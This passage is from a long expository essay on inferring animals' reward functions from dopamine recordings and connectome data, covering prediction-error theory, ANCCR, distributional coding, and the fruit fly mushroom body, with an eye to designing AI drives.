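In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like the error in the ice-cream example:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

When a monkey got an unexpected drop of juice, the neurons fired a burst. Once the monkey had learned that a cue preceded the juice, they fired at the cue and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice then failed to come, their firing dipped at the moment it was due. The equation also accounts for the dip. If the juice is worth 1 and no further reward follows it, missing juice gives an error of 0 − 1 = −1.

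Solving the equation for the reward gives *r* = δ + *V*(*s*) − γ*V*(*s′*). If the animal expected nothing beforehand and expects nothing afterwards, both values are 0 and the error equals the reward. Otherwise, the researcher has to estimate the values. A common proxy is how fast a thirsty mouse licks before its water arrives. Mistakes in these estimates carry over to the inferred reward, so if the estimate of *V*(*s*) is 0.2 too high, the reward will also be 0.2 too high.

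The scale of the signal is uncertain too. *Dopamine Modulates Adaptive Prediction Error Coding in the Human Midbrain and Striatum* (Diederen, Ziauddeen and colleagues, 2017) describes evidence that the brain codes prediction errors relative to how much the rewards vary. If neurons divided the error by the spread of rewards, an error of 10 among rewards that vary by 10 would look the same as an error of 1 among rewards that vary by 1. Researchers would then need to correct for this scaling before comparing the reward for food in one experiment with the reward for company in another.

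### Two reward functions with the same errors

Suppose γ is 0.9 and a mouse has learned that a tone is followed by food with a reward of 1. The value is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 during the wait after the tone and 1 when the food arrives. The error is 0 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 during the wait and 1 − 1 = 0 when the food arrives.

Suppose another mouse likes the food just as much but finds the wait unpleasant, with a reward of −0.5. It values the wait at −0.5 + 0.9 = 0.4. Its error during the wait is −0.5 + 0.9 − 0.4 = 0, and its error at the food is also 0, so recordings from these two moments would be the same for both mice.

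The error at the start of the tone could still distinguish the fussy mouse from the plain one. If neither mouse expects anything before the tone, this error is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the plain mouse and 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 for the fussy one. But if the fussy mouse also enjoys hearing the tone, with a reward of 0.45, its error rises to 0.81 and nothing in the recording distinguishes the two mice.

| Moment | Plain mouse's reward | Fussy mouse's reward | Error in both mice |
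|---|---|---|---|
| The tone sounds | 0 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| The mouse waits | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| The food arrives | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The fussy mouse's rewards are a potential-based shaping of the plain mouse's, with Φ equal to 0.5 during the wait and 0 elsewhere. The match holds for any Φ, provided that the shaped animal's values are lower by Φ:

$$\big[r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + \gamma\big[V(s') - \Phi(s')\big] - \big[V(s) - \Phi(s)\big] = \delta$$

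The roadmap proposes combining inverse reinforcement learning with brain data in the hope of reducing the ambiguity in the inferred reward. The combination can't remove the ambiguity that shaping causes, because shaping changes neither the best behaviour nor the prediction errors. It should help with the mouse that prefers spout A but tends to choose the other, since a burst of dopamine when it unexpectedly gets water from A is evidence that it likes A.

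Recordings from the very first trial identify the reward only if the researcher knows what the animal expected before it had learned anything. If both mice start with values of 0, the plain mouse's errors are 0, 0 and 1, while the fussy mouse's are 0.45, −0.5 and 1. But if the fussy mouse starts out valuing the wait at −0.5, its error at the tone is 0.45 − 0.45 = 0, its error during the wait is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, and the two mice match from the first trial. They go on matching because equal errors change their values by equal amounts. Eric Wiewiora proved in 2003 that, in general, adding shaping rewards has the same effect on learning as starting with different values.

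Animals probably don't start out expecting nothing, though it would be convenient to assume so. Kutlu, Zachry and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine signaling in the nucleus accumbens core mediates latent inhibition*, found that new, neutral cues evoke dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, part of the mouse's striatum, and that the response fades with repetition. Either mice find novelty rewarding, or they start out expecting good things from whatever is new. If they expect good things, their dopamine should dip when nothing follows the cue, but it would also dip if they enjoy novelty and dislike the anticlimax.

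A researcher can reasonably assume that tones are not innately rewarding, but whether social signals are is what she wants to find out. A baby who responds to a smile may find smiles rewarding or may be born expecting something good to follow them. The expectation should fade if nothing good ever follows, while the reward should not. In ordinary life, though, food and warmth keep following smiles, which would sustain the expectation.

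### Rewards that depend on the body

The *r* in the equation is a reward that the brain computes from signals about the body and the world, not the drop of water that the experimenter delivers. In songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how well the bird has just sung, a reward that no experimenter provides. Even when the reward is food, the computation involves the hypothalamus, which regulates hunger and thirst. In *Modulation of accumbens dopamine by MCH neurons during learning and consummatory behavior*, Potter, Toth and colleagues (2026) studied hypothalamic neurons that drive eating for pleasure and interact with the dopamine system.

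Rewards have several components, and a single error signal reveals only their sum. If a warm drink gives a cold, thirsty mouse a reward of 0.6 for the water and 0.4 for the warmth, the recording shows 1. Researchers can warm the mouse beforehand and see how much of the response is left, but they have to guess which of the mouse's needs they should vary. In fruit flies, researchers can trace separate inputs to the dopamine neurons.

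Some dopamine signals don't encode an amount of reward, as the rat and mouse experiments on neutral cues and habitual actions suggested. Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex*, found that dopamine neurons in rats fired more when the rats got extra drops and also when the flavour of the drops changed. Solving the equation for *r* would therefore assign a reward to the new flavour merely because it was different. Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, blocked dopamine neurons at the transition from a reward to a cue, which abolished the associations that animals normally learn from that sequence. They suggest that dopamine errors are a general teaching signal, not a signal of value.

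Satiety complicates the equation further. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed a formula for homeostatic rewards. Let *d*ᵢ be the distance between the body's current level of some quantity, such as water, and its ideal level. The drive combines all these distances, and the reward for an event is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

$$D = \Big(\sum_i d_i^{\,n}\Big)^{1/m}, \qquad r = D_{\text{before}} - D_{\text{after}}$$

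With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, a mouse that is 4 units short of water and lacks nothing else has a drive of √256 = 16. If each drink supplies one unit, the first four drinks lower the drive to 9, 4, 1 and 0, so their rewards are 7, 5, 3 and 1. A fifth drink overshoots the ideal and has a reward of −1. Needs also interact in this model. If the mouse is also 3 units short of food, the first drink lowers the drive from √337 to √162, so its reward is about 5.6 instead of 7.

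Averaging over a session mixes all of these rewards. The mouse also values each drink less as it becomes less thirsty, so researchers have to track its physiology to tell whether a shrinking dopamine response reflects a smaller reward or a better prediction.

The model also gives a less contrived example than the plain and fussy mice of two reward functions with the same errors. Suppose one mouse is indifferent to being thirsty but enjoys relief, as in the formula. Another gets no pleasure from relief but suffers from thirst at every moment, so its reward is −(1 − γ)*D*. These rewards differ by shaping, with Φ equal to the drive. Both mice start with a drive of 16 and expect to stay thirsty, but a surprise drink lowers the drive to 9, where they expect it to remain. With γ at 0.9, the relief-loving mouse has an error of 7. The suffering mouse values staying at 16 as −16 and staying at 9 as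 −9, so its error is −0.9 − 8.1 + 16, which is also 7. Both mice would drink equally eagerly. An observer could not tell from their choices or their dopamine errors whether they drink for pleasure or to escape discomfort.

Rewards also change with age and social setting. Recordings from adults could therefore miss the rewards that shaped them as children, when much of their learning took place.

### Dopamine neurons that disagree

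The discussion so far has assumed that all dopamine neurons carry the same error signal. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* (2019) was still close to that view, describing a rather stereotyped prediction-error response that differs between neurons in only one parameter. Newer analyses have found more variety among neurons.

Researchers at DeepMind and Harvard tested an idea from AI called distributional reinforcement learning, in which a system learns many predictions about a reward, some optimistic and some pessimistic. The predictions vary because some units give more weight to good surprises and others to bad ones. Suppose a cue leads to a reward of 10 half the time and nothing otherwise. A unit that weights both kinds of surprise equally settles on a prediction of 5. One that learns three times faster from good surprises settles on 7.5, and one that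 learns three times faster from bad surprises settles on 2.5. If a reward of 5 arrives, the optimistic unit has an error of −2.5 and the pessimistic unit an error of +2.5.

Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, found that dopamine neurons in mice differ in how large a reward must be before their firing rises above baseline instead of dipping below it. The mice received random amounts of liquid between 0.1 and 20 microlitres. In response to 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 neurons fired significantly above their baseline and 10 fired significantly below it. Each neuron's switching point was fairly consistent, correlating at 0.58 between two halves of the data. In another task, cues announced a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of reward. Of 31 neurons, 10 responded to the 50% cue more optimistically than average and 9 more pessimistically.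 About 3 would be expected to stand out by chance.

The task with varying reward amounts used six mice, and most neurons were recorded in different sessions, so differences in the mice's mood or thirst could have produced some of the variety among neurons. Two findings make this less likely. The pattern also appeared within the one mouse with many recorded cells, where 6 of 16 neurons fired above baseline and 5 below, and neurons' optimism was unrelated to how eagerly the mice licked. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (2024) reports a similar spread in the anterior cingulate cortex of primates.

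To recover the reward, a researcher would have to calibrate each neuron separately. If she assumed a shared prediction of 5 in the example above, she would infer a reward of 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 from the optimistic unit and 7.5 from the pessimistic one. Using each unit's own prediction, she would get the correct answer of 5 from both. Dabney and colleagues could find each neuron's switching point because they knew how much liquid the mice got, but researchers can't give affection in measured amounts.

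Neurons may also discount the future at different rates. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, modelled an agent as a collection of smaller agents, each with its own γ. Together they discounted hyperbolically, steeply over short delays and gently over long ones. Masset and colleagues reported in 2025 that dopamine neurons in mice discount at different rates. Suppose food worth 10 comes two steps after the start of a tone. A neuron with a γ of 0.9 responds to the tone with 8.1, and a neuron with a γ of 0.5 responds with 2.5. If a researcher used 0.9 for both, she would infer from the second neuron that the tone itself has a reward of 2.5 − 8.1 = −5.6, and wrongly conclude that the mouse dislikes it.

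The feature-specific account goes furthest in dividing the signal. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, it grew out of puzzling recordings by Ben Engelhard, which Nathaniel Daw, a theorist at Princeton, at first advised fitting to the standard model. Mice ran through a virtual T-shaped maze in which towers appeared on the left and right, and got a reward for turning towards the side with more towers. At the moment of reward, most dopamine neurons responded alike. Before that, as the mice ran through the maze, some neurons responded to the towers on one side, and others to the mouse's position or its viewing angle.

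In the feature-specific model, the value is a weighted sum of features of the situation. With *N* neurons, each has an error based on its own feature φᵢ and weight *w*ᵢ, plus an equal share of the reward:

$$\delta_i = \frac{r}{N} + w_i\big(\gamma \varphi_i(s') - \varphi_i(s)\big)$$

The errors add up to the ordinary δ, which would explain why measurements that average over many neurons resemble the standard model. But a single neuron can be very misleading. When the model's network learned the maze task, its errors also followed the pattern on the walls, which repeated every 43 centimetres and had nothing to do with the reward. Someone solving for *r* with one such neuron could wrongly conclude that the mouse finds the pattern rewarding.

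The mouse recordings support part of this account. Neurons that preferred towers on one side responded more strongly when a new tower made the correct choice clearer than when it made the choice less clear. This difference is expected of an error signal but not of a purely visual response. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* (2024) also found visual responses that fit the model, but notes that they could instead come from the superior colliculus, a visual area of the midbrain. If the model is right, researchers can recover the total error despite the variety among dopamine neurons, as long as they record enough of them.

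### Does dopamine signal prediction errors at all?

All of these accounts keep the prediction error in some form. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, argue that dopamine signals something else. In their model, ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), an animal that receives something important looks back for events that preceded it more often than chance would predict, and dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth learning. ANCCR often predicts the same dopamine responses as a prediction-error model, so Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests for which the two models predict different responses, and measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of mice.

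In one test, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random, about every 12 seconds. If dopamine signals a prediction error, the first drops should produce the largest responses, because the mice expect nothing. Under ANCCR, the response should start low and grow, because it depends on how far the recent rate of rewards, including the current drop, exceeds the usual rate. The response grew in every mouse, though the mice had licked eagerly from the first drop. In another test, a cue that had predicted sugar water stopped doing so, but it kept triggering dopamine release well after the mice had stopped licking in response to it. Jeong and colleagues also suppressed dopamine neurons between the second of two cues and the reward. On the standard account this should have prevented learning, but all the mice learned.

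Applying the usual equation to these recordings would give strange rewards. The growing responses would suggest that the mice were coming to like sugar more. The mice later stopped licking, which implied that they no longer expected anything from the tone, so the dopamine that remained would suggest that the tone had become rewarding in itself.

Jeong and colleagues concede that an unusual way of dividing a task into situations might rescue the standard account, but they object that the freedom to choose any division makes the account impossible to disprove. The strongest answer so far comes from Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They taught mice that an odour led to water 75% of the time, then gave some of the mice extra water at other times without warning and gave others the same extra water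 after a different odour. In both groups, the chance of water without the first odour rose from 0 to 50%, and half of all rewards now followed that odour. A model based on either figure should therefore predict the same dopamine response to the first odour in both groups. Yet the response fell sharply in the eight recorded mice with unannounced water and much less in the five with announced water.

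The standard equation explains this if the gap between trials has a value. Unannounced water gives it one, and the response to the odour is the odour's discounted value minus the value of the gap. With a discount factor of 0.9, the response to an odour worth 0.9 is 0.81 if the gap is worthless and 0.51 if the gap is worth 0.3. Qian and colleagues tried four ways of representing the gap. In the best one, the mouse judges whether it is still early in the gap or the next trial is nearly due. To address the complaint that such choices are arbitrary, they trained artificial networks that received only the odours and rewards, and the networks developed a similar representation on their own.

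This is a good defence of prediction errors, though the experiment was not designed to explain the growing responses to sugar in inexperienced mice. It also makes *r* harder to find. A researcher who assumed that the gap had no value would calculate 0.51 − 0.81 = −0.3 and conclude that the mice disliked the odour. She has to know how the animal divides up time, and the four representations would give her different answers.

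Both camps' views have changed. Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, call the original theory "probably too simple" but defend a modified prediction error. One of their puzzles is why dopamine sometimes ramps up as an animal approaches a reward. Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), including several of the ANCCR researchers, returned to this puzzle in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*. They found ramps only when the gaps between trials were short relative to the trials. Any theory now has to explain that dependence, and researchers who measure ramps under one schedule cannot assume they will appear under another.

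The two theories agree most closely about familiar rewards that arrive at times the animal can't predict. In ANCCR, the dopamine response to such a reward settles at roughly the reward's value to the animal. On the standard account, the response is the reward minus what the animal expects from the setting, so larger rewards should still give larger responses. Responses to randomly timed rewards that the animal has long known are therefore the safest basis for ranking simple rewards such as water and sugar. Responses to cues are much less safe, because in ANCCR they measure learned causal importance and the equation for *r* does not apply to them.

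Even the sign of the reward is uncertain if Jeong and colleagues are right. In their model, punishments also count as important events whose causes are worth learning, so a rise in dopamine need not mean the animal liked what happened. Someone who treated every rise as a reward could train an AI to seek things the animal was trying to avoid.

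## The fruit fly mushroom body, a reward-learning circuit with a full wiring map

A mouse that enjoys relief from thirst and a mouse that suffers from thirst can make the same choices and have the same dopamine errors, but the inputs to their dopamine neurons might differ. The first mouse should have an input that fires when it drinks, and the second should have one that fires for as long as it is thirsty. To look for such inputs, researchers need to know which neurons connect to the dopamine neurons. They know this best in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, because they have a connectome of its whole brain, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them. Flies learn which odours predict food or danger mainly in the mushroom body, a structure on each side of the brain.

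### From odours to approach and avoidance

About 150 projection neurons carry smell signals to the mushroom body's main cells, the Kenyon cells. In *The connectome of the adult Drosophila mushroom body provides insights into function*, Li, Lindsey and colleagues (2020) counted 1,927 Kenyon cells on the right side of one fly's brain. Each one receives input from about six projection neurons and fires only when several of them are active together. Inhibition across the whole population of Kenyon cells further reduces their activity, so an odour activates only a small percentage of them.

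*The neuronal architecture of the mushroom body* (Aso, Hattori and colleagues, 2014) describes a Kenyon cell's six inputs as a random combination that differs from fly to fly. Li and colleagues found some regularities, since certain types of Kenyon cell favour certain odour channels. But an odour's pattern of Kenyon cells mostly has no built-in meaning, so the fly has to learn whether the odour is good or bad. Innate responses to odours seem to rely on a different region, the lateral horn.

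Kenyon cells send long parallel fibres through a series of 15 compartments, though each cell reaches only some of them. In each compartment, the fibres connect to a few output neurons. Each type of output neuron receives input from between 122 and 1,694 Kenyon cells. When researchers artificially activate a single type, the fly approaches or backs away, depending on the compartment.

Each compartment also receives dopamine. Each of the about 20 types of dopamine neuron sends its fibres to one compartment, or at most two. One group, PPL1, mostly signals punishment and has a single cell of each type on each side of the brain. The other group, PAM, mostly signals reward and has 3 to 26 cells of each type. Punishment dopamine generally reaches compartments whose output promotes approach, and reward dopamine generally reaches compartments whose output promotes avoidance.

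### How dopamine changes the response to an odour

If a Kenyon cell is active shortly before dopamine arrives in a compartment, its connection to that compartment's output neurons usually gets weaker. The connection keeps its strength if the Kenyon cell is silent or the compartment receives no dopamine. The output neuron's firing doesn't seem to matter, so this is not a Hebbian rule.

Suppose an odour drives the approach and avoidance outputs at 10 each, so an untrained fly has no preference. If each pairing of the odour with sugar cuts the avoidance output by 20%, that output falls to 8, then 6.4, then 5.1. The approach output is still 10, so the fly now walks towards the odour. If a second odour shares a tenth of its Kenyon cells with the first, its avoidance output drops only to about 9.5 after the same three pairings.

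The order of events matters too. Jiang and Litwin-Kumar (2021), in *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center*, write the rule for a connection of strength *w* as

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \bar{D}\,K - \bar{K}\,D$$

where *K* is the firing rate of the Kenyon cell, *D* is that of the dopamine neuron, and the bars mark traces of recent activity that fade over seconds. If a brief odour comes first and its trace has faded to 0.5 when a unit pulse of dopamine arrives, the connection changes by −0.5. If the dopamine comes first, the change is +0.5. Sugar that arrives just before an odour would therefore make the odour slightly repellent, at least in the model.

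*Dopaminergic neurons write and update memories with cell-type-specific rules* reported that compartments also differ in how they store and update memories, depending on their type of dopamine neuron. A fly can learn to avoid an odour quickly through one punishment neuron but need more trials through another. Some of these differences come from other chemicals that the neurons release along with dopamine.

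### How researchers made the map

Aso and colleagues began with light microscopy and genetics, screening 7,000 fly strains that each switch on a marker gene in a particular set of cells. They then combined pairs of strains so that only the cells common to both lit up, which produced more than 400 combinations that strongly labelled mushroom body neurons. They found 21 types of output neuron and 20 types of dopamine neuron, and established the 15 compartments. On average, 12 strains labelled each cell type, which suggested that few types remained undiscovered.

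Light microscopes can show that two neurons occupy the same place, but not that they connect. To see synapses, researchers need electron microscope images of extremely thin layers of the brain. Software and human proofreaders then trace each neuron from layer to layer. *A connectome of a learning and memory center* mapped part of the mushroom body this way in 2017. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* (Scheffer, Xu and colleagues, 2020) then mapped about 22,500 neurons from a large part of one female fly's brain.

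Li and colleagues used the larger map to analyse the mushroom body and the neurons just before and after it, which together make up about a third of the central brain. They identified 12 new types of output neuron, although earlier evidence suggested that nearly all had been found. These neurons also receive signals from outside the lobes, the part of the mushroom body that contains the compartments. At least five of this kind connect strongly to neurons that run down to the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so the mushroom body has a fairly direct path to movement. About 8% of Kenyon cells receive mainly visual signals.

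*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2023 preprint, 2024 journal article) later mapped the whole brain of an adult female fly, with about 130,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. The map includes both hemispheres and the sensory inputs, so researchers can follow a path from a light-sensitive cell in the eye to the neurons that control movement. The 2020 map lacked the region where taste signals arrive, so Li and colleagues had to find the missing parts of the taste neurons in images of another fly.

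### What feeds the dopamine neurons

Li and colleagues traced the inputs to all 158 dopamine neurons that serve the mushroom body on one side of the brain. They took the 50 neurons with the most synapses onto each subtype, 901 in total, and sorted them by shape into 402 groups.

Taste has the most direct route to the dopamine neurons. Neurons from the taste region are a major source of their input, and some are very selective. One connects to no dopamine neurons except those of a compartment called α1. Flies need the α1 dopamine neurons to form lasting memories of nutritious sugar. Another connects only to a punishment neuron. These selective neurons are probably the closest thing in the map to a wire that carries an innate reward or penalty.

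The other strong inputs come from scattered parts of the brain, mostly outside the primary sensory areas. None is an obvious line from the legs, although researchers had expected to find a clear path for electric shock because shock, heat and bitter taste all seem to act through the same few punishment neurons. Li and colleagues conclude that most of the information has already gone through a good deal of processing. So the fly's brain appears to work out how good or bad an event is in many places, before the signal reaches the dopamine neurons.

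The map can also help separate the rewards that a dopamine signal adds together. In flies, different rewards activate partly different dopamine neurons. Sugar's sweet taste and its nutritional value can each drive learning through overlapping but distinct sets of these neurons, and water has its own set. In Asterisk, Marblestone compares this arrangement with Byrnes's Thought Assessors, learned circuits that would each predict one innate reaction.

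The labels "reward" and "punishment" don't always hold, even within a single compartment. In the γ3 compartment, the wiring divides the dopamine neurons into two subtypes, one that shares inputs with punishment neurons and one that shares inputs with reward neurons. Earlier experiments found that shock excites γ3 dopamine neurons and sugar suppresses them, and that suppressing them artificially is enough to make an odour attractive. So for at least some of these cells, a fall in activity works as a reward.

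Many dopamine neurons also receive signals from the output neurons that they help to train. Li and colleagues found this feedback in all five PPL1 neurons they analysed for it and in 99 of 150 PAM neurons. The feedback often stays within one compartment, but it also links different ones. A dopamine signal can therefore depend on both the event and what the fly has already learned.

*Dopamine-mediated interactions between short- and long-term memory dynamics* (2024) observed this by imaging the spikes of neurons in more than 500 flies during odour training. In the first rounds of training, two punishment neurons create a short-term memory by weakening an output neuron that normally inhibits two other punishment neurons. Once free of this inhibition, those two neurons respond to the odour according to its innate value plus its learned value, which allows a long-term memory to form. The 2020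 map contains the connections that this account requires.

To isolate the innate reward, a researcher has to separate it from the learned part. Suppose an odour has an innate value of −0.2 and a fly has learned to add −0.6 because of shocks. A recording made after training would show a signal for the total, −0.8. The researcher would also need recordings from untrained flies, and even those flies have had some experience of odours.

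Flies can also learn that the absence of something bad is good. If researchers repeatedly pair one odour with shock and present another without it, flies gradually become attracted to the second odour. Li and colleagues found direct connections that could explain this. Training weakens an output neuron that inhibits certain reward neurons, so those neurons then respond more strongly to the safe odour. No sugar, water or other obvious reward is present, so a list of things flies innately like would miss this source of dopamine.

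### Do flies compute prediction errors?

Under the rule in the worked example, every sugar pairing weakens the same connections, however well the fly already predicts the sugar. If flies learned from prediction errors instead, each pairing would have less effect as their predictions improved. How a researcher should interpret flies' dopamine signals depends on which kind of learning they use.

Rajagopalan, Darshan and colleagues tested this with a foraging task in *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila* (2023). A single fly in a Y-shaped chamber chose between two odours hundreds of times. When it reached the end of an arm, a half-second flash of red light sometimes activated its sugar-sensing neurons, which had been genetically altered to respond to light. The fly tasted sweetness without eating, so it never became full. The researchers set the chance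 of reward for each odour and changed it after every 80 choices.

The flies divided their choices roughly in proportion to the rewards. If 70% of the rewards came from one odour, the fly chose that odour somewhat less than 70% of the time. Psychologists have found this pattern, called matching, in many species. The flies also based their choices on several past trials, and their choices took 15 to 20 trials to settle after the odds changed.

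A rule without expectations can't easily produce this behaviour. In the worked example, suppose one odour brings sugar on 80% of visits and the other on 20%. After 100 visits to each, the avoidance output has almost vanished for the better odour and fallen to about 1% of its starting value for the worse one, so the fly would approach both equally. Now suppose the dopamine signal is the reward minus the average of recent rewards, which is 0.5. A rewarded visit then gives a signal of 0.5 and weakens the avoidance connection, while an unrewarded visit gives −0.5 and strengthens it. The fly's preference can therefore follow the reward probabilities.

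Rajagopalan and colleagues fitted both kinds of rule to the choices of 18 flies. The rules with expectations fit better on average, but the simple rule fit some flies better, and those flies tended to match less closely. In a second experiment, the researchers bypassed the sugar sensors and activated the reward dopamine neurons directly. If the brain normally subtracts the expected reward before or at these neurons, direct activation should remove the subtraction and leave the flies with the simple rule. The results roughly agreed with this prediction. Flies learned to prefer an odour that brought sweetness 80% of the time over one that brought it 20% of the time, but eight flies given direct activation at the same odds showed no reliable preference.

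This is decent evidence that flies compare rewards with an expectation, but there are other possible explanations for the second experiment. The researchers note that light may not activate neurons deep in the brain as effectively. Another possibility is that activating the dopamine neurons caused an immediate aversion, which held down the flies' preference in the foraging task. Lozada-Perdomo, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dual roles of Drosophila reward-encoding dopamine neurons* that activating the whole population of reward dopamine neurons makes flies avoid the place where it happens and interferes with feeding, even as the flies learn to like the accompanying cue. Dopamine neurons probably excite the avoidance output neurons immediately, while weakening the Kenyon cell connections that will drive those output neurons later.

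It would also mislead anyone who inferred rewards from behaviour alone. An observer who saw a fly leave the light would conclude that the light was a punishment, while one who tested the fly the next day with the accompanying odour would conclude that the light was a reward.

The expectation in the foraging model is a running average of past rewards, which is much simpler than a value function that depends on the situation and on what usually follows it. Other findings suggest that flies form richer expectations. After shock training, flies can unlearn their fear of an odour when it comes without the shock, which requires a subset of reward dopamine neurons. A prediction error would have this effect, because a missing shock is better than expected. Flies can also learn from a cue that only predicts a reward. Fly larvae follow a remembered odour only if it promises more reward than they currently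 have, according to work cited in *A connectome of a learning and memory center*. *An internal expectation guides Drosophila egg-laying decisions* argues that females judge a place to lay eggs against what they have recently encountered, though this need not involve the mushroom body.

Jiang and Litwin-Kumar asked what a circuit with this layout would need in order to do such things. They built a network with 200 Kenyon cells, 20 output neurons, 20 dopamine neurons and 60 feedback neurons. As a stand-in for evolution, they used gradient descent to adjust the connections among the output, dopamine and feedback neurons until the network learned well. Then they froze those connections and let only the Kenyon cell connections change, through the dopamine rule. Networks with feedback could form an association, weaken it when the reward stopped, and learn from a cue that predicted another cue.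 Networks without feedback failed at the last two tasks. When they had to handle all three, they also made errors on 42% of the simple associations, while networks with feedback made none.

In the successful networks, no single dopamine neuron had to carry a reward prediction error. The neurons responded to various mixtures of reward, novelty and other variables, and the error appeared in the pattern across all of them. If real flies work like this, finding the error would require recording many types of dopamine neuron at once, as in the feature-specific account of mice. But the model shows only that such a circuit could work this way. Jiang and Litwin-Kumar left most of the connection strengths free instead of taking them from a map, and they chose the correct response to each odour themselves.

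There are other interpretations of the same anatomy. *An incentive circuit for memory dynamics in the mushroom body of Drosophila* (Gkanias, McCurdy and colleagues, 2022) includes motivation in its model of the circuit. *A linear discriminant analysis model of imbalanced associative learning* treats a compartment as a classifier that learns to separate odours paired with a reward or punishment from odours that aren't. Learning to classify odours this way doesn't require predicting total future reward.

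### What the wiring leaves out

A connectome records which neurons connect and how many synapses they share, but not how strongly each synapse acts, which is what changes when a fly learns. Two flies with the same wiring diagram could respond in opposite ways to the same odour. Li and colleagues also point out that a group of inputs with many synapses may have little effect if its neurons rarely fire at the same time, while a smaller group that fires together may have a large effect. They consider this the largest uncertainty in inferring function from synapse counts.

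Whether a connection excites or inhibits can matter even more. Suppose an avoidance output neuron sends feedback to the dopamine neuron in its own compartment. Sugar adds 10 to the dopamine signal, and the feedback adds or subtracts half the output neuron's activity, which falls from 10 to 5.1 over three pairings in the worked example. If the feedback excites, the response to sugar plus odour falls from 15 to 12.6, a little like a prediction error. If it inhibits, the response grows from 5 to 7.4, so the fly reacts more strongly to sugar as it learns to predict it. The wiring diagram is the same in both cases. Researchers can often guess the sign from the chemical a neuron releases, but for many neurons in the map a computer predicted that chemical from the images.

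The map also leaves out direct electrical connections between neurons and signalling by chemicals that drift to more distant cells. For example, *Reward signaling in a recurrent circuit of dopaminergic neurons* (Lyutova, Selcho and colleagues, 2019) found evidence that Kenyon cells in larvae signal back to reward dopamine neurons, and that activating these Kenyon cells along with an odour is enough to make larvae like that odour. The Kenyon cells release peptides, small protein-like molecules that can act over longer distances than ordinary transmitters.

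Simulating even one neuron requires more than a map of its connections. *The cellular architecture of memory modules in Drosophila supports stochastic input integration* models an output neuron with its 948 Kenyon cell inputs. The neuron's shape and synapses came from electron microscope images, but its electrical properties had to come from separate recordings in living flies. In the model, a synapse's position hardly matters, so a few active Kenyon cells can control the neuron's firing wherever they connect.

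A fly's state also changes what it finds rewarding. Thirsty flies learn about water, hungry flies seek food odours, and some dopamine neurons respond differently to odours depending on how well fed the fly is. A hungry fly and a full one can still have the same connectome. The connections also change as the fly develops, so a map of the adult can't show which rewards trained the larva. A newly hatched larva has about 70 mature Kenyon cells on each side of its brain, eight compartments and seven confirmed dopamine neurons.

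Individual flies also differ. The fly in the 2020 map lacked one of the output neuron types that Aso and colleagues had described. Both large maps come from females, and males learn some things that females don't, such as when to give up courting. But Li and colleagues found the same general organization in three compartments of a male fly, which suggests that the basic plan is consistent across flies.

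One practical limit is that a dopamine neuron's number of inputs depends on which connections are counted. When Li and colleagues counted only connections with at least five synapses, a typical dopamine neuron had 31 input neurons. When they required at least ten, it had six. Ignoring weak connections made sense because many may be errors, but a reward function built from 31 inputs could differ a lot from one built from six.

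Nobody can yet use the complete map to write down the fly's reward function. It would have to give the dopamine signal in each compartment for any event and any state of the fly. For α1, it might start with the sugar content of a meal, multiplied by something that rises with hunger. The map supplies candidate variables, but not their weights or how they combine. *Future avenues in Drosophila mushroom body research*, a 2024 review, describes a similar gap in explaining how molecules, wiring and activity together control an individual fly's behaviour.

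The gap is easier to work on in flies than in most animals, because researchers can use genetic strains like those of Aso and colleagues to record or activate many cell types one at a time. They would have to do this for the 402 groups of input neurons, in hungry and full flies, before and after learning. No strain yet separates some of the subtypes that Li and colleagues found, such as the two in γ3.

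## Innate drives in mammals and how they reach learned concepts

Some of the fly's taste neurons connect almost directly to its dopamine neurons, so the genome can make sugar rewarding by specifying a few connections. It is much harder to see how a genome could make a colleague's respect rewarding. No gene can specify which neurons will represent "colleague", because each person's cortex forms that concept years after birth. The same problem applies to the drives that an AI designer would most want to copy, such as compassion for a friend. Byrnes has a detailed proposal for how the brain solves this problem. Experiments in rodents and birds support some of the proposal, but the part about compassion is mostly conjecture.

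### The learning and steering subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, part of his series on brain-like AI, he assigns the cortex, striatum and cerebellum to the learning subsystem and estimates that they make up more than 90% of the human brain. Until they have learned something, their output helps the animal no more than chance would, like the output of an artificial network with random weights. The steering subsystem, which consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth, and Byrnes thinks it contains the innate drives.

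Genes would still set the cortex's learning rules, its large-scale wiring and how fast it learns at each age, so the cortex would not be a blank slate. The steering subsystem can also change somewhat with experience. One circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes a mouse more aggressive the more fights it has won, but this requires little more than keeping a count of wins.

The steering subsystem also has its own access to the senses. In mice, a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds connects directly to one that makes the mouse run. Such detectors are crude. A spider detector, for example, would respond to some centipedes and miss a motionless spider.

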